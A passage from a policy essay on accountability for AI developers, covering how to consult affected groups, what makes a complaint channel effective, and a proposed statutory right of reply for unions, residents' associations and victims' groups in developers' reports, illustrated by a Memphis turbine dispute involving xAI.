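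Consultation works best for groups that already have representatives. Data workers have unions, and residents have neighborhood associations. Women in fake sexual images often have nothing in common except the tool someone used against them, and rejected job applicants don't know that they belong to an affected group. Organizations for survivors of sexual abuse could speak for some of the women. For job seekers, a random survey would probably represent more people than a meeting. A developer that chooses whom to consult could leave out its critics, and a regulator could reduce that risk by choosing some of the participants.

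Complaint channels handle harms one person at a time. The UN Guiding Principles set criteria for an effective channel, including that people can find and use it, that they know what will happen and when, and that the company learns from the complaints. A form that works only for account holders would exclude a woman harmed by an image tool she has never used, or a father who has found his daughter's conversations with a chatbot. Data workers need to be able to complain without breaching their confidentiality agreements. A developer should publish how many complaints it receives, how long it takes to respond and how often it remedies the harm.

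None of the frameworks gives affected groups a right of reply in the developer's own report. US shareholders have long had a similar right, which lets those with enough stock put a proposal and a supporting statement of up to 500 words in the materials a company sends out before its annual meeting. A law could give a recognized union, residents' association or victims' organization the same space next to the figures about its members, and let the company respond.

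A right of reply would cost little, and it would expose disputes that a verifier might miss or settle in private. It would need rules against revealing personal data or unfixed security flaws, and someone would have to decide which organizations qualify. In Memphis, it would have let residents publish the thermal-camera count of 33 hot turbines alongside xAI's application for 15.
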